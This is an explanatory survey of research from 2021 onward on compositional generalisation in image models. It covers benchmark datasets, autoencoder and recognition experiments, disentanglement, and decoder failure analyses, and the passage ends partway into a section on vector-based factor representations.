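# Compositional generalisation in vision models: proofs and experiments from 2021 to 2023

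## What it means for an image model to recombine known parts

Compositional generalisation is a model's ability to handle combinations that were absent from its training data, when every part or value in them was present. In images, the parts are objects, and the values belong to properties such as shape, colour, size and position. A model trained on red pills and blue cubes generalises compositionally if it can also draw or recognise a blue pill. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups tested this on small artificial image datasets, while others proved conditions under which a model must succeed.

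Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Lost in Latent Space*. They trained networks to reproduce pictures of one object in a coloured room, leaving out every picture of a pill in the blue-to-purple half of the colour range. The training set still included pills in other colours, such as red and orange, and other shapes in blue and purple. The networks reproduced the training pictures successfully, but when given a pill in a withheld colour, they typically got the colour right and the shape wrong, for example by drawing a sphere. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, that networks replaced a withheld pairing of colour and shape with one from the training set.

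### Factors, supports and the two-factor grid

A factor is one property that varies across the images, such as shape or object colour. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, write an image as $x = g(y)$, where $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ lists the factor values and $g$ is a renderer that turns them into pixels. The renderer stays the same between training and test, and only the support changes, which is the set of values that $y$ can take in a dataset. A latent is any variable used to generate an image, whether it is a true factor like shape or a number that a network has learned to use in its place.

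Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, start from the condition that the two supports do not overlap:

$$\operatorname{supp} P_{\text{train}} \cap \operatorname{supp} P_{\text{test}} = \emptyset$$

Here $P$ is the distribution over combinations of factor values, so no combination occurs in both the training and test sets. This condition is too weak on its own. A test on purple pills would satisfy it even if no purple object had appeared in training, and a failure on that test would reveal little about the model's ability to recombine known parts. Each value must therefore also occur somewhere in training. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this rule when choosing training combinations in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*.

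To illustrate the difference, suppose the images form a grid of two factors, with three shapes in five sizes. The training set omits sizes 3 and 5 for all shapes, and the pill at size 4.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | trained | trained | interpolation | trained | extrapolation |
| Sphere | trained | trained | interpolation | trained | extrapolation |
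| Pill | trained | trained | interpolation | recombination | extrapolation |

Only the pill at size 4 tests recombination, because the network has seen pills and size 4 separately. Size 3 is a new value between known ones, and size 5 is outside the known range.

The same network can perform very differently in different parts of such a grid. Sethi and colleagues trained diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, to draw shapes of a requested size at a requested position. Trained on three quarters of the combinations, the models got the position right in 100% of the unseen pairings and the size right in 99.7%. When the requested size lay outside the training range, size accuracy fell to 21.8%. A benchmark score that pooled these cases would hide the near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairings.

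The names vary from paper to paper. Schott and colleagues call the pill-at-size-4 case composition, while Sethi and colleagues call it compositional interpolation, although it contains no new values. Many authors write "combinatorial generalisation", and some use it interchangeably with "compositional generalisation". *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) points out that "combinatorial generalisation" has no agreed definition.

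### How many combinations there are

The room pictures in the pill test come from Shapes3D, which Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, released as a set of computer renderings. It has six factors: 10 floor hues, 10 wall hues, 10 object hues, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 angles. Every combination appears exactly once, which gives

$$10 \times 10 \times 10 \times 8 \times 4 \times 15 = 480{,}000$$

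images. Yet 15 images can show every single value. Take one picture for each angle, and run through the hues, sizes and shapes along the way, starting again whenever a list ends. That is one picture in 32,000. A seventh factor with ten values would raise the number of combinations to 4.8 million, and 15 pictures would still show every value.

Those 15 pictures would be a very poor training set, though. The angle alone would predict everything else in them, so a network could memorise 15 scenes without separating wall colour from shape. A fair test of recombination requires training pictures that show every value, but this is far from enough to ensure that a network succeeds. The proofs of 2021 to 2023 are attempts to establish which larger sets are enough.

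Large collections of photographs also lack many possible combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tabulates which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a web collection of captioned images, and finds that most pairs never do. Plausible pairs that rarely or never occur include "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

How much of the grid the experimenter removes also matters. The 2021 study by Montero and colleagues contains two Shapes3D tests that both count as recombination. In the first, recombination-to-element, they restricted all six factors at once, withholding only cylinders of one size, at one angle, with floor, wall and object hues each from the upper half of the range. That comes to $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$ images in the dataset's grid. In the second, recombination-to-range, they withheld one shape in half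 of the object hues, whatever the values of the other factors, which removes 60,000 images, an eighth of the dataset. When only 125 images are missing, a network can rely on almost identical images that remain in training. The second test leaves far fewer close matches, and the blue and purple pills are a test of this type.

Camposampiero and colleagues place test images on a scale by counting how many relevant factor values each one shares with the closest training image. If the task involves size, shape and hue, a test image that shares two values with its closest training image is easier than one that shares only one, and an image that shares none counts as extrapolation. Some earlier benchmarks sat at opposite ends of this scale, so their scores are hard to compare.

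Two more datasets recur in this research:

- dSprites, by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, contains 737,280 small black-and-white images of a white square, ellipse or heart, in 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions.
- MPI3D, by Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, contains 1,036,800 photographs of 3D-printed objects on a robotic arm. Its seven factors are object colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour and the two joint angles of the arm. Two simulated copies, one crude and one realistic, cover the same combinations.

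Like Shapes3D, both datasets contain every combination of their factors, so an experimenter can remove any block of combinations and still have the correct images to test against, which no collection of web photographs allows.

### Encoders, decoders and what they are supposed to recover

The networks in the pill test are autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of latents, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into an image. Training rewards a close match between input and output, and because the list is short, the network has to represent the image compactly. When a withheld pill comes out as a sphere, the encoder may have assigned the image the latents of some other object, or the decoder may have received the right latents and drawn the wrong thing.

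Most of the early experiments used a variational autoencoder. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over latents $z$ in place of a single point, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution departs from a simple fixed one, $p(z)$, usually a bell curve with independent coordinates. A popular variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1. This pushes the latents towards independence and is meant to produce a disentangled representation, in which each factor has its own part, such as one latent for wall hue and another for size.

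Perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that a model has recovered the true latents. If a dataset shows a dot moving horizontally and vertically, a network could use those two coordinates as its latents, or two diagonal ones, and reproduce every image perfectly either way. Identifiability guarantees that a model which fits the data perfectly has recovered the true latents, up to harmless relabelling such as a change of order. Unlabelled independent images do not give this guarantee without further assumptions, but some methods obtain it from extra information, such as pairs of related images. Schott and colleagues caution that even then the guarantee covers only the training distribution and assumes infinite data. A model may have the correct latents for every red pill and every blue cube and still get a blue pill wrong, so showing that it generalises to new combinations takes a separate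 argument.

Scenes with several objects can be described using slots, which are blocks of latents that each describe one object. A red pill and a blue cube would occupy two slots, each with its own shape and colour. Slots may also matter for single objects. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) considers the suggestion that the earlier networks failed because they never divided the picture into its parts, and so had no separate element whose properties they could change.

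To find out what a network has encoded, researchers often attach a probe, a simple model that they train to read a factor from the network's features or outputs. Schott and colleagues, for example, freeze the encoder and train a small network to predict the factor values from its latents. They score the predictions by R², the share of variance predicted correctly:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

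where $y_i$ is the true value for image $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean. Perfect predictions score 1. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a model can fall below zero if its errors are larger than that. A low score on withheld combinations does not by itself locate the fault, since the probe as well as the encoder may have failed to carry over.

### Where the expectation came from

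The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised this question about earlier neural networks, then called connectionist models, in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988). They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by mental representations with parts that recombine, and they doubted that connectionist models had such parts.

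One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments applies to pictures almost unchanged. If a mind represented a belief as a set of features, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would yield the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because the set doesn't show who goes with whom. Similarly, the set {red, blue, pill, cube} doesn't show which object is red. Assigning each property to the right object is called the binding problem. Each whole combination could have its own feature, but Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the number of primitive features would become enormous. Shapes3D would need 57 features with one per value, but 480,000 with one per combination. They accepted that a network could implement a symbolic machine, but criticised networks that lack combinatorial structure at the level of thought.

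Neural network researchers reached a similar ideal through statistics. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) listed as one of their working assumptions that "what one learns about one factor generalizes in many configurations of the other factors". They supported the use of many separate features with a counting argument. A clustering method that gives each region of the input its own code needs about $N$ parameters to distinguish $N$ regions, whereas features that can switch on and off in any pattern can distinguish a number of regions that grows exponentially. This argument covers what a code can express, but not whether training on some of the patterns will produce the right output for the rest, which is where the pill test fails.

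*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) explicitly set out to improve AI's capacity to make "infinite use of finite means", a phrase it borrowed from Wilhelm von Humboldt. Disentanglement seemed to offer a route, since a network with one latent for shape and another for colour should be able to set the two independently. One such model provided some early evidence by drawing a room with a combination of wall, floor and object colours that it had never seen. But Montero and colleagues objected in 2021 that the reports did not make clear what the training set had excluded, so the successes might have come from the easy kind of test, in which near-identical pictures remain in the training set.

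### What each kind of evidence can establish

Research since then includes proofs, controlled experiments and measurements on pretrained models. The paper by Uselis and colleagues contains all three, so it is a convenient example.

Their proof concerns features with linear factorisation, in which the feature vector of a combination is the sum of one vector per concept, so that $u_{\text{blue pill}} = u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{pill}}$. With such features, two training combinations per value are enough to classify all the others perfectly. This result is more general than any experiment could provide, but it applies only to features that factorise linearly, and the theorem does not establish whether training ever produces them. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) instead assumes that recombination succeeds and derives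 what the features must then look like. Such a result can rule out models whose features lack the required structure, but it cannot guarantee that a model with that structure will succeed.

In their controlled experiment, Uselis and colleagues trained a standard image classifier from scratch, varying how many values each factor had and how many combinations the classifier saw. Test accuracy improved with more varied combinations but not with more images of the same ones. Because they chose the training set, they knew it contained none of the test pairs and could credit the improvement to variety. They deliberately picked the version of each network with the highest test accuracy, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get.

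The results of experiments like this depend on the networks and images used. Gondal and colleagues found that representations learned on simulated images transferred poorly to photographs of the same robotic arm. Results can also vary with the random seed. When Sethi and colleagues trained one model ten times with different seeds and asked for arrows at angles outside the training range, four runs had an average error below 2 degrees, while three collapsed near the farthest angle, with errors above 30 degrees. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a design cannot succeed.

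Uselis and colleagues tested DINO, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Both are pretrained models that people actually use, and their accuracy on unseen combinations was above chance but imperfect. The combinations were unseen only by the probe trained on the models' features, and may well have appeared in the pretraining data. Sethi and colleagues therefore argue that benchmark scores cannot show whether a pretrained generator is generalising or retrieving familiar patterns. Where the training data are public, searching the captions helps a little, but captions can omit the relevant combination, as when a photograph captioned "kitchen" includes a blue pill on the counter.

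## Controlled tests of autoencoders and factor-reading networks

Besides having unclear training sets, the early reports of successful recombination by disentangled networks did not compare more disentangled networks with less disentangled ones, so a network with thoroughly mixed latents might have done just as well. Montero and colleagues made this comparison in 2021. They trained six autoencoders under different amounts of pressure to separate the factors: a plain variational autoencoder, β-VAEs with β at 8 and 12, and three settings of FactorVAE, a variant that penalises statistical dependence between latents. They ran three random seeds of each and reported the most disentangled run, the case most favourable to disentanglement.

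To score disentanglement, the researchers fitted a regression from the latents to each true factor and used the weights to see which factors each latent helped to predict. A latent that helps to predict only one factor is fully disentangled, and a network scores 1 if all its active latents are fully disentangled.

### Autoencoders that fall back on similar pictures

For the easy test on dSprites (recombination-to-element), Montero and colleagues divided the range of each of the five factors into three parts, giving $3^5 = 243$ blocks of combinations. They withheld only one block, which contained small ellipses near the bottom right corner, rotated by between 120 and 240 degrees. The hard test (recombination-to-range) withheld every square in the right half of the picture, whatever its size, rotation or vertical position. These squares make up a sixth of the dataset, or 122,880 images. The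 networks still saw squares on the left, and ellipses and hearts on the right, during training.

All the networks passed the easy test and failed the hard one, regardless of how disentangled they were. The results were much the same when the withheld images were large squares, or squares rotated beyond 90 degrees. Disentanglement changed only how the networks failed. Those with mixed latents tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

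Results on Shapes3D followed the same pattern, with a few exceptions. When pills in hues from cyan onwards were withheld from training, the networks sometimes reproduced a cyan pill correctly but usually failed on a magenta one. Cyan is close to green, and the training set contained green pills. Montero and colleagues concluded that the networks were generalising by overall similarity to training pictures. This also explains why the networks passed the easy test.

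Training a network to copy pictures may put too little pressure on it to use its latents as separate controls. To test this, the group designed an image-composition task. The network receives two pictures and an instruction that names a factor, and it must redraw the first picture with that factor taken from the second. If the factor is shape, for example, it might have to replace a heart with the second picture's ellipse while keeping the heart's position and size. The task produced highly disentangled latents without any extra penalty. The error below is the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better.

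| Withheld from training | Disentanglement | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small block (element) | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| One shape over half a range | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Half of all horizontal positions (extrapolation) | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

Test error was lower than training error in the easy case, probably because small ellipses have few pixels to get wrong. In the hard case, test error was about seven times the training error, and the networks again confused the shapes.

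None of the trained autoencoders was perfectly disentangled, so imperfect latents could still have explained their failures. Montero and colleagues therefore removed the encoder and trained a decoder to draw images directly from the true factor values. On Shapes3D they trained it for 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 65 for the full autoencoders. Its error on withheld images was lower than the autoencoders', but its pictures still did not show the withheld combination. A decoder can achieve low error by drawing the room correctly, since the room covers most of the pixels, even if it puts the wrong object in the middle. Deeper decoders did no better.

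### Networks that read factors from images

Drawing an image may be harder than recognising what is in it. Schott and colleagues tested recognition by training networks to predict the value of every factor in an image. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches. Four approaches learn latents without factor labels (the β-VAE and three methods that use pairs of related images), so the group added a probe to read the factors from the latents. Another ten are network designs trained from scratch on labelled images, and the last three start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

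The group used dSprites, Shapes3D, the real photographs from MPI3D and a new dataset, CelebGlow. They made CelebGlow by taking 1,000 faces from a pretrained image generator and varying smile, age and blondness in six steps each, which gave 216,000 images. They trained on about 30% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 70%.

The next table gives R² for each dataset, first on a random split and then on the composition split, where the test images contain only unseen combinations.

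| Approach | dSprites | Shapes3D | CelebGlow | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE with probe | 0.78 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.68 → 0.44 | 0.79 → −0.06 |
| SlowVAE (image pairs) with probe | 0.87 → 0.21 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.70 → 0.54 | 0.89 → −0.17 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.82 → 0.33 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 → 0.57 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 1.00 → 0.26 |
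| ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.94 → 0.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.24 |
| DenseNet | 0.92 → 0.65 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 0.44 |

Networks appear to solve Shapes3D but do very poorly on MPI3D. Schott and colleagues suggest that the layout of the images explains the difference. In Shapes3D the floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D it must first find the arm, and parts of the scene may be hidden. Using real photographs does not seem to matter, since networks scored similarly on the crude simulated copy of MPI3D.

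The two composition splits also differ, despite their shared name. One removes a corner of the factor grid from training, and that corner makes up most of the grid. On Shapes3D, a training image must have the first value of at least one of four factors: floor hue, wall hue, object hue and camera angle. Changing the camera in any test image to its first angle therefore produces a training image. So the networks had seen every pair and triple of values from those four factors, and lacked only the test images' combinations of all four.

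On MPI3D, every training image has at least one of the arm's two joint angles in the first six of its 40 positions, which leaves 1,156 of the 1,600 angle pairs unseen. When both joints are at the far end, the closest training image has one of them 34 positions back. This must account for some of the gap between the two datasets, although the published scores do not show how much.

Neither split involves shape, because Schott and colleagues did not divide factors that have no natural order. They never withheld pills of a certain colour in their Shapes3D test, so its near-perfect scores do not conflict with the failures that Montero and colleagues found.

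The dSprites scores also need a correction. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no network can predict its rotation reliably, even on a random split. When the group kept only rotations below 90 degrees, most networks scored about 1.00 on the random split. On the composition split, DenseNet scored 0.98, a convolutional network that also receives the coordinates of each pixel scored 0.99, the plain convolutional network scored 0.53, and the β-VAE scored 0.04. Network design clearly matters on this dataset. The same coordinate-aware network scored only 0.28 on MPI3D, with a large spread between seeds.

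### New values are a different problem

Schott and colleagues also tested extrapolation, where the plain convolutional network that scored 1.00 on Shapes3D composition scored only 0.49. To describe the errors, the group compared each prediction's distance from the training mean with the true value's distance from it:

$$r = \frac{|f(x)_j - \bar{y}_j|}{|y_j - \bar{y}_j|}$$

Here $f(x)_j$ is the network's prediction for factor $j$, $y_j$ is the true value and $\bar{y}_j$ is the training mean. A ratio below 1 means that the prediction is closer to the training mean than the true value is, and most ratios fell between 0 and 1. A network shown a heart larger than any in training tends to predict a size it has already seen. Different designs made very similar errors. When only one factor had a new value, the networks usually still predicted the others correctly, which Schott and colleagues describe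 as a kind of modularity.

The group measured the pull towards the mean only for new values, so this finding can't be assumed to hold for composition. On MPI3D, pretraining raised ResNet-50's extrapolation score from 0.22 to 0.54 but left its composition score almost unchanged.

### Encoder error and decoder error

A wrong drawing can come from an encoder that produces the wrong latents or a decoder that draws the wrong picture from the right latents. The 2021 test with true factor values had shown that decoders can fail on their own. In 2022, Montero and colleagues looked for encoder errors.

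They needed latents so well separated that anyone could tell where an unseen combination belonged. For this they returned to the composition task, and mixed the latents of the two pictures with the rule

$$z_{\text{out}} = z_{\text{og}} \odot (1 - c) + z_{\text{trans}} \odot c$$

where $z_{\text{og}}$ and $z_{\text{trans}}$ are the latents of the original picture and of the picture that supplies the new value, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The vector $c$ selects which entries to replace. In one version it simply copies the instruction, with a 1 for the factor to change and 0 elsewhere, and in another the network learns it. The network also had to reproduce both input pictures, so its encoder and decoder together formed an ordinary autoencoder.

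On dSprites the group again withheld squares in the right half of the picture, and on Shapes3D they withheld pills coloured blue to purple. On MPI3D they withheld cylinders over half the range of one joint, with the other joint fixed. They then plotted the two latents that best matched the restricted factors. The training combinations formed a lattice, with a separate position for each pair of values. The unseen combinations spread out and overlapped the positions of training combinations, when they should have filled the gaps in the lattice. The effect was strongest on dSprites and Shapes3D and weaker on MPI3D.

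Two further experiments tested whether a poor decoder had spoiled the encoder, since the two had trained together. In the first, the group dropped the decoder and trained the encoder directly on the true factor values. In the second, they trained a decoder on all of dSprites, including squares on the right, froze it, and trained a new encoder with those squares missing. This decoder could already draw the withheld pictures, so the encoder only had to supply the right latents. In both experiments the encoder again misplaced the unseen combinations.

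So both halves can fail separately. A better decoder will not rescue an encoder that reports an ellipse when it sees a square.

### Why some combinations succeed

The same networks passed other tests. Montero and colleagues withheld from training the images that combined warm-coloured floors with cold-coloured walls in Shapes3D, and those that showed cylinders or spheres against a salmon background in MPI3D. The table shows results for one type of network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, which constrains the latents of the whole dataset rather than those of each image. The errors are squared pixel errors, which can be compared within a row but not between datasets.

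| Withheld combination | Training error | Test error | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: squares on the right | 2.0 | 45.1 | 0.98 |
| Shapes3D: blue-to-purple pills | 7.5 | 224.2 | 0.97 |
| MPI3D: cylinders over half of one joint's range | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| Shapes3D: warm floors with cold walls | 5.9 | 32.9 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D: cylinders and spheres on salmon | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.97 |

Montero and colleagues explain the difference by which pixels the factors control. Floor hue and wall hue control separate sets of pixels, so a network can learn a mapping for each without having to combine them. The group calls such combinations non-interactive. Shape and position, however, jointly determine the same pixels. A pixel may be white for a square at one position and black after the square shifts slightly, and position alone does not predict this. A network must learn how the two factors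 work together in these interactive combinations.

The share of images withheld does not consistently predict which tests succeeded. On Shapes3D, the successful floor-and-wall test withheld less than the failed pill test, roughly 6% of the images against 10%. On MPI3D, however, the successful salmon test withheld more than the failed cylinder-and-joint test, about a sixth against about an eighth. This favours the interaction account. The salmon test also shows that shape is not difficult in itself, since shape was one of the withheld factors.

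The floor-and-wall row counts as a success, but its test error was more than five times its training error. With a learned $c$, the same kind of network did much better, with an error of 5.1 in training and 6.4 on the test.

Whether factors interact does not predict every result either. The group also trained networks on pictures of a single circle, where the only factors are horizontal and vertical position. These interact, because together they determine which pixels the circle covers. When the withheld circles lay in a patch in the middle of the picture, the network placed them correctly, and its error rose only from 116 to 158. When they lay in the top right corner, the error rose from 114 to 4,313. The middle patch had training examples on all sides, unlike the corner. The networks also failed the middle test when the group added a second shape and withheld triangles, but not squares,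 from the middle.

Two more specialised autoencoders did not help. One has discrete latents, which might suit a factor like shape. It failed on the squares, but its latents were also poorly disentangled. The other represents each factor with ten numbers and models how factor values transform. It passed the floor-and-wall test but failed on the pills and the squares.

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, still treat interacting factors as the hard case. They reuse the composition task and withhold squares on one side, but give their networks the factor values instead of images. Their new layer stores each value bound to the name of its factor, such as "red" to "colour". It had lower error on unseen combinations than an ordinary attention layer or a simple residual network. To make two factors interact, they add an input computed from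 both, such as the sum of size and position. This interaction is much milder than the one between shape and position in pixels, and the experiment compares only single layers.

### Does disentanglement help after all?

Schott and colleagues reported two results that seem to contradict the work of Montero's group. Across their four methods for learning latents, more disentangled networks scored higher, with a correlation of 0.63. Their probe also reached an R² of at least 0.99 on every split when they gave it the true factor values instead of learned latents, whereas a decoder tested by Montero's group failed with the same perfect input.

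The probe only had to copy the factor values it was given, in some runs with the sign reversed. Each output depends on exactly one input, so a new combination of inputs poses no new problem. A decoder, however, has to turn the values into pixels, and most pixels on or near the object depend on several factors at once. The probe experiment shows that the probe did not limit the recognition results. Because the experiment contains no images, it gives no evidence about whether a network could obtain such latents from an unseen combination or draw a picture from them.

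A less obvious explanation for the correlation is that Schott and colleagues measured disentanglement on the latents of both training and test images. An encoder that scatters unseen combinations will score lower on this measure, and the probe will also do worse on its latents, so the two scores should rise and fall together. Montero and colleagues fitted their 2021 measure to training images only and found no relationship. Their networks could disentangle the training images and still misplace unseen combinations.

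The correlation also pools several datasets and splits, and it varied between them. It was not statistically significant for composition on Shapes3D, where nearly every network scored close to the maximum. The most disentangled methods were not the best overall. On MPI3D composition, the highest score among the four was 0.11, compared with 0.44 for a DenseNet trained on labels.

### Forced rendering

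The 2021 decoder test showed that a decoder can fail even when given perfect latents, but not how the failure arises. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a task simple enough to trace the cause. A decoder receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and must draw an $N \times N$ picture with one blurred spot at that point. The training set leaves out every spot in a large central square, or in an area of the same size in a corner, but still includes every value of $x$ and every value of $y$.

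The group encoded the coordinates in several ways, including as two plain numbers and as two long vectors, since earlier work had suggested that vector codes might help. $x$ and $y$ always had separate inputs, so the input was perfectly disentangled. Standard decoders failed in the withheld region with all the codes. They drew several spots at once, typically lined up with the requested $x$ or $y$.

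These extra spots come from the training pictures. Liang and colleagues found that the output for an unseen pair is close to a sum of two outputs. One is what the decoder draws for the requested $x$ with an average of all the training codes for $y$, and the other is what it draws for the requested $y$ with an average for $x$. The decoder overlays memorised pictures that match on either coordinate. The group describes this with a similarity rule:

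$$K = \kappa_x + \kappa_y - \kappa_x \kappa_y$$

where $\kappa_x$ is 1 if two points share the same $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_y$ does the same for $y$. $K$ is 1 if either coordinate matches, which makes it a logical "or". A single spot needs "and", because it belongs only where the right column crosses the right row.

The group also measured how much the factors mix inside the network. At each layer, they compared the direction in which the activity shifts when $x$ changes slightly with the direction in which it shifts when $y$ changes. If the two directions are at right angles, the factors are still separate. The separation declined from layer to layer. Disentangled inputs therefore do not guarantee that the factors stay separate in the layers that generate the image, which is consistent with the 2021 results for decoders.

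Liang and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which make the network turn each coordinate into a picture of its own before combining them. One changes the architecture. Every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ gets its own sheet of $N \times N$ numbers, and a penalty keeps each sheet simple. If $\lambda^{(n)}$ are the strengths of the basic patterns that add up to a sheet, the main part of the penalty is

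$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = -\eta_1 \sum_n \tilde{\lambda}^{(n)} \ln \tilde{\lambda}^{(n)}, \qquad \tilde{\lambda}^{(n)} = \frac{[\lambda^{(n)}]^2}{\sum_m [\lambda^{(m)}]^2}$$

with $\eta_1$ setting its weight. It is smallest when a single pattern dominates. A second penalty discourages patterns that single out particular rows or columns. With both in place the sheets developed stripes, and the network drew spots correctly even in a withheld corner. The sheets alone were not enough. Without the penalties the network had the lowest error on the training region and the highest on the withheld one.

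For the other remedy, the group added pictures of single stripes to the training data, with a vertical stripe for each $x$ and a horizontal one for each $y$, $2N$ in all. A decoder trained only on stripes drew a cross for an unseen pair. Once the training set also included some ordinary spots from outside the withheld region, it drew a spot. With spots alone, the number of training pictures needed to place 90% of spots correctly grew roughly as $N^3$, so doubling the width of the picture required about eight times as much data. With stripes added, the number grew in proportion to $N$.

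This probably does not carry over to pills and squares, because a stripe can show one coordinate on its own, but any picture of a shape also gives it a size and a position. Liang and colleagues do not claim that the approach is universal, and they did not test it on dSprites or Shapes3D.

A decoder that generalises could also help with recognition. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) contrasts two ways of obtaining an image's latents. One trains an encoder $\hat{g}$ and uses $\hat{g}(x)$ directly, and the other inverts a trained decoder $\hat{f}$ to get $\hat{f}^{-1}(x)$. For images outside the training domain, inversion requires a gradient-based search for latents from which the decoder reproduces the image. This search avoids the encoder errors reported in 2022, but it needs a decoder that draws unseen combinations correctly. The paper also notes that the problem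 has no unique solution without restrictions on how images arise from their latents, because different image-generating processes can agree on all the training data but differ everywhere else.

### Recognition networks in 2025

Camposampiero and colleagues ran the most thorough test of networks that read factors from images since that of Schott and colleagues, training more than 5,000 models on six datasets. The datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D, Cars3D (renderings of cars), CLEVR (scenes of simple solids) and I-RAVEN (panels from visual puzzles). The models included newer designs such as vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. They counted a prediction as correct only if every relevant factor was right.

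A number $c$ sets where a split falls on the similarity scale, and higher values make the test easier. Each factor has an excluded range of values, and the split removes an image from the training set if at least $c + 1$ of its factors fall in their excluded ranges. At $c = 1$, two such factors are enough, so some test images share only one relevant value with their closest training image. One split covers all the factors together, whereas the older method withholds one pair of factors at a time and requires a new training run for every pair.

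Difficulty followed $c$ closely. Camposampiero and colleagues kept the number of training images and the number of distinct combinations fixed, so they attribute the effect to similarity alone. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models were almost perfect at intermediate values of $c$ and struggled at $c = 1$. They place the composition splits of Schott and colleagues at the easy end of the scale and the tests by Montero and colleagues at the hard end, which explains much of the apparent conflict over Shapes3D.

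The results on MPI3D are harder to reconcile. The newer models did considerably better on it than those of 2021, but Camposampiero and colleagues could not identify the reason because they had also changed the image processing, the networks and the task, which went from estimating numbers to choosing categories. Shape remained a weak point, and most models consistently had trouble with particular pairs of factors, such as shape and size. Uselis and colleagues saw a related imbalance when they tested pretrained models on MPI3D. The models performed nearly perfectly on colour but worse on shape.

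Pretrained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch, and training for up to 240 times as long made little difference. Using a separate network for each factor helped most, with an average gain of 21 percentage points over ConvNeXt. But this multiplies the size of the model, so the group designed a smaller version, the attribute invariant network, which has a separate first layer and final readout for each factor but shares the layers between. The table compares the three designs, each built from a ResNet-18, by accuracy on unseen combinations.

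| Design | Extra parameters | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | none | 41.6% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Attribute invariant network | 6.4–16% | 54.0% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| Separate network per factor | 300–600% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

Camposampiero and colleagues prove that, in the middle design, an error on one factor never changes the first-layer weights that belong to another. Mistakes about colour, for instance, do not change the weights of the shape layer. This proof covers only training updates and does not imply that the shape layer will ignore colour. They say that neither design guarantees full independence between factors. Even with a label for every factor and a separate network to read each one, accuracy on unseen combinations of car properties stayed below 50%.

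## Experiments that code each factor as a vector instead of one number

Giving every factor its own network improved recognition but required many more parameters. Two earlier studies had instead changed the form of the representation, which required fewer parameters. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, compared autoencoders that compress an image into ten numbers with autoencoders that compress it into a string of symbols. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, represented each factor as a vector of several numbers instead of a single number and reported large gains.

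### Reading factors from a frozen autoencoder

Xu and colleagues tested how easily simple probes could predict the factors from the features of a network trained without labels. They randomly split each dataset, using a tenth for training and the rest for testing. They trained an autoencoder on the unlabelled training images, froze it, and fitted probes to its features using a few labelled training images, usually 500. Ridge regression predicted numerical values, scored by R² with negative scores set to zero, and logistic regression predicted categories, scored by accuracy. Both probes are linear, so they can only weight and add the features.

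The disentangled networks were β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs. The β-TCVAE uses the same kind of penalty as FactorVAE but estimates it differently. These networks were compared with an emergent-language autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a message of about ten symbols from a vocabulary of, for example, 256, and its decoder reconstructs the image from the message. The symbols have no preassigned meanings, so the encoder and decoder must learn a shared code during training.

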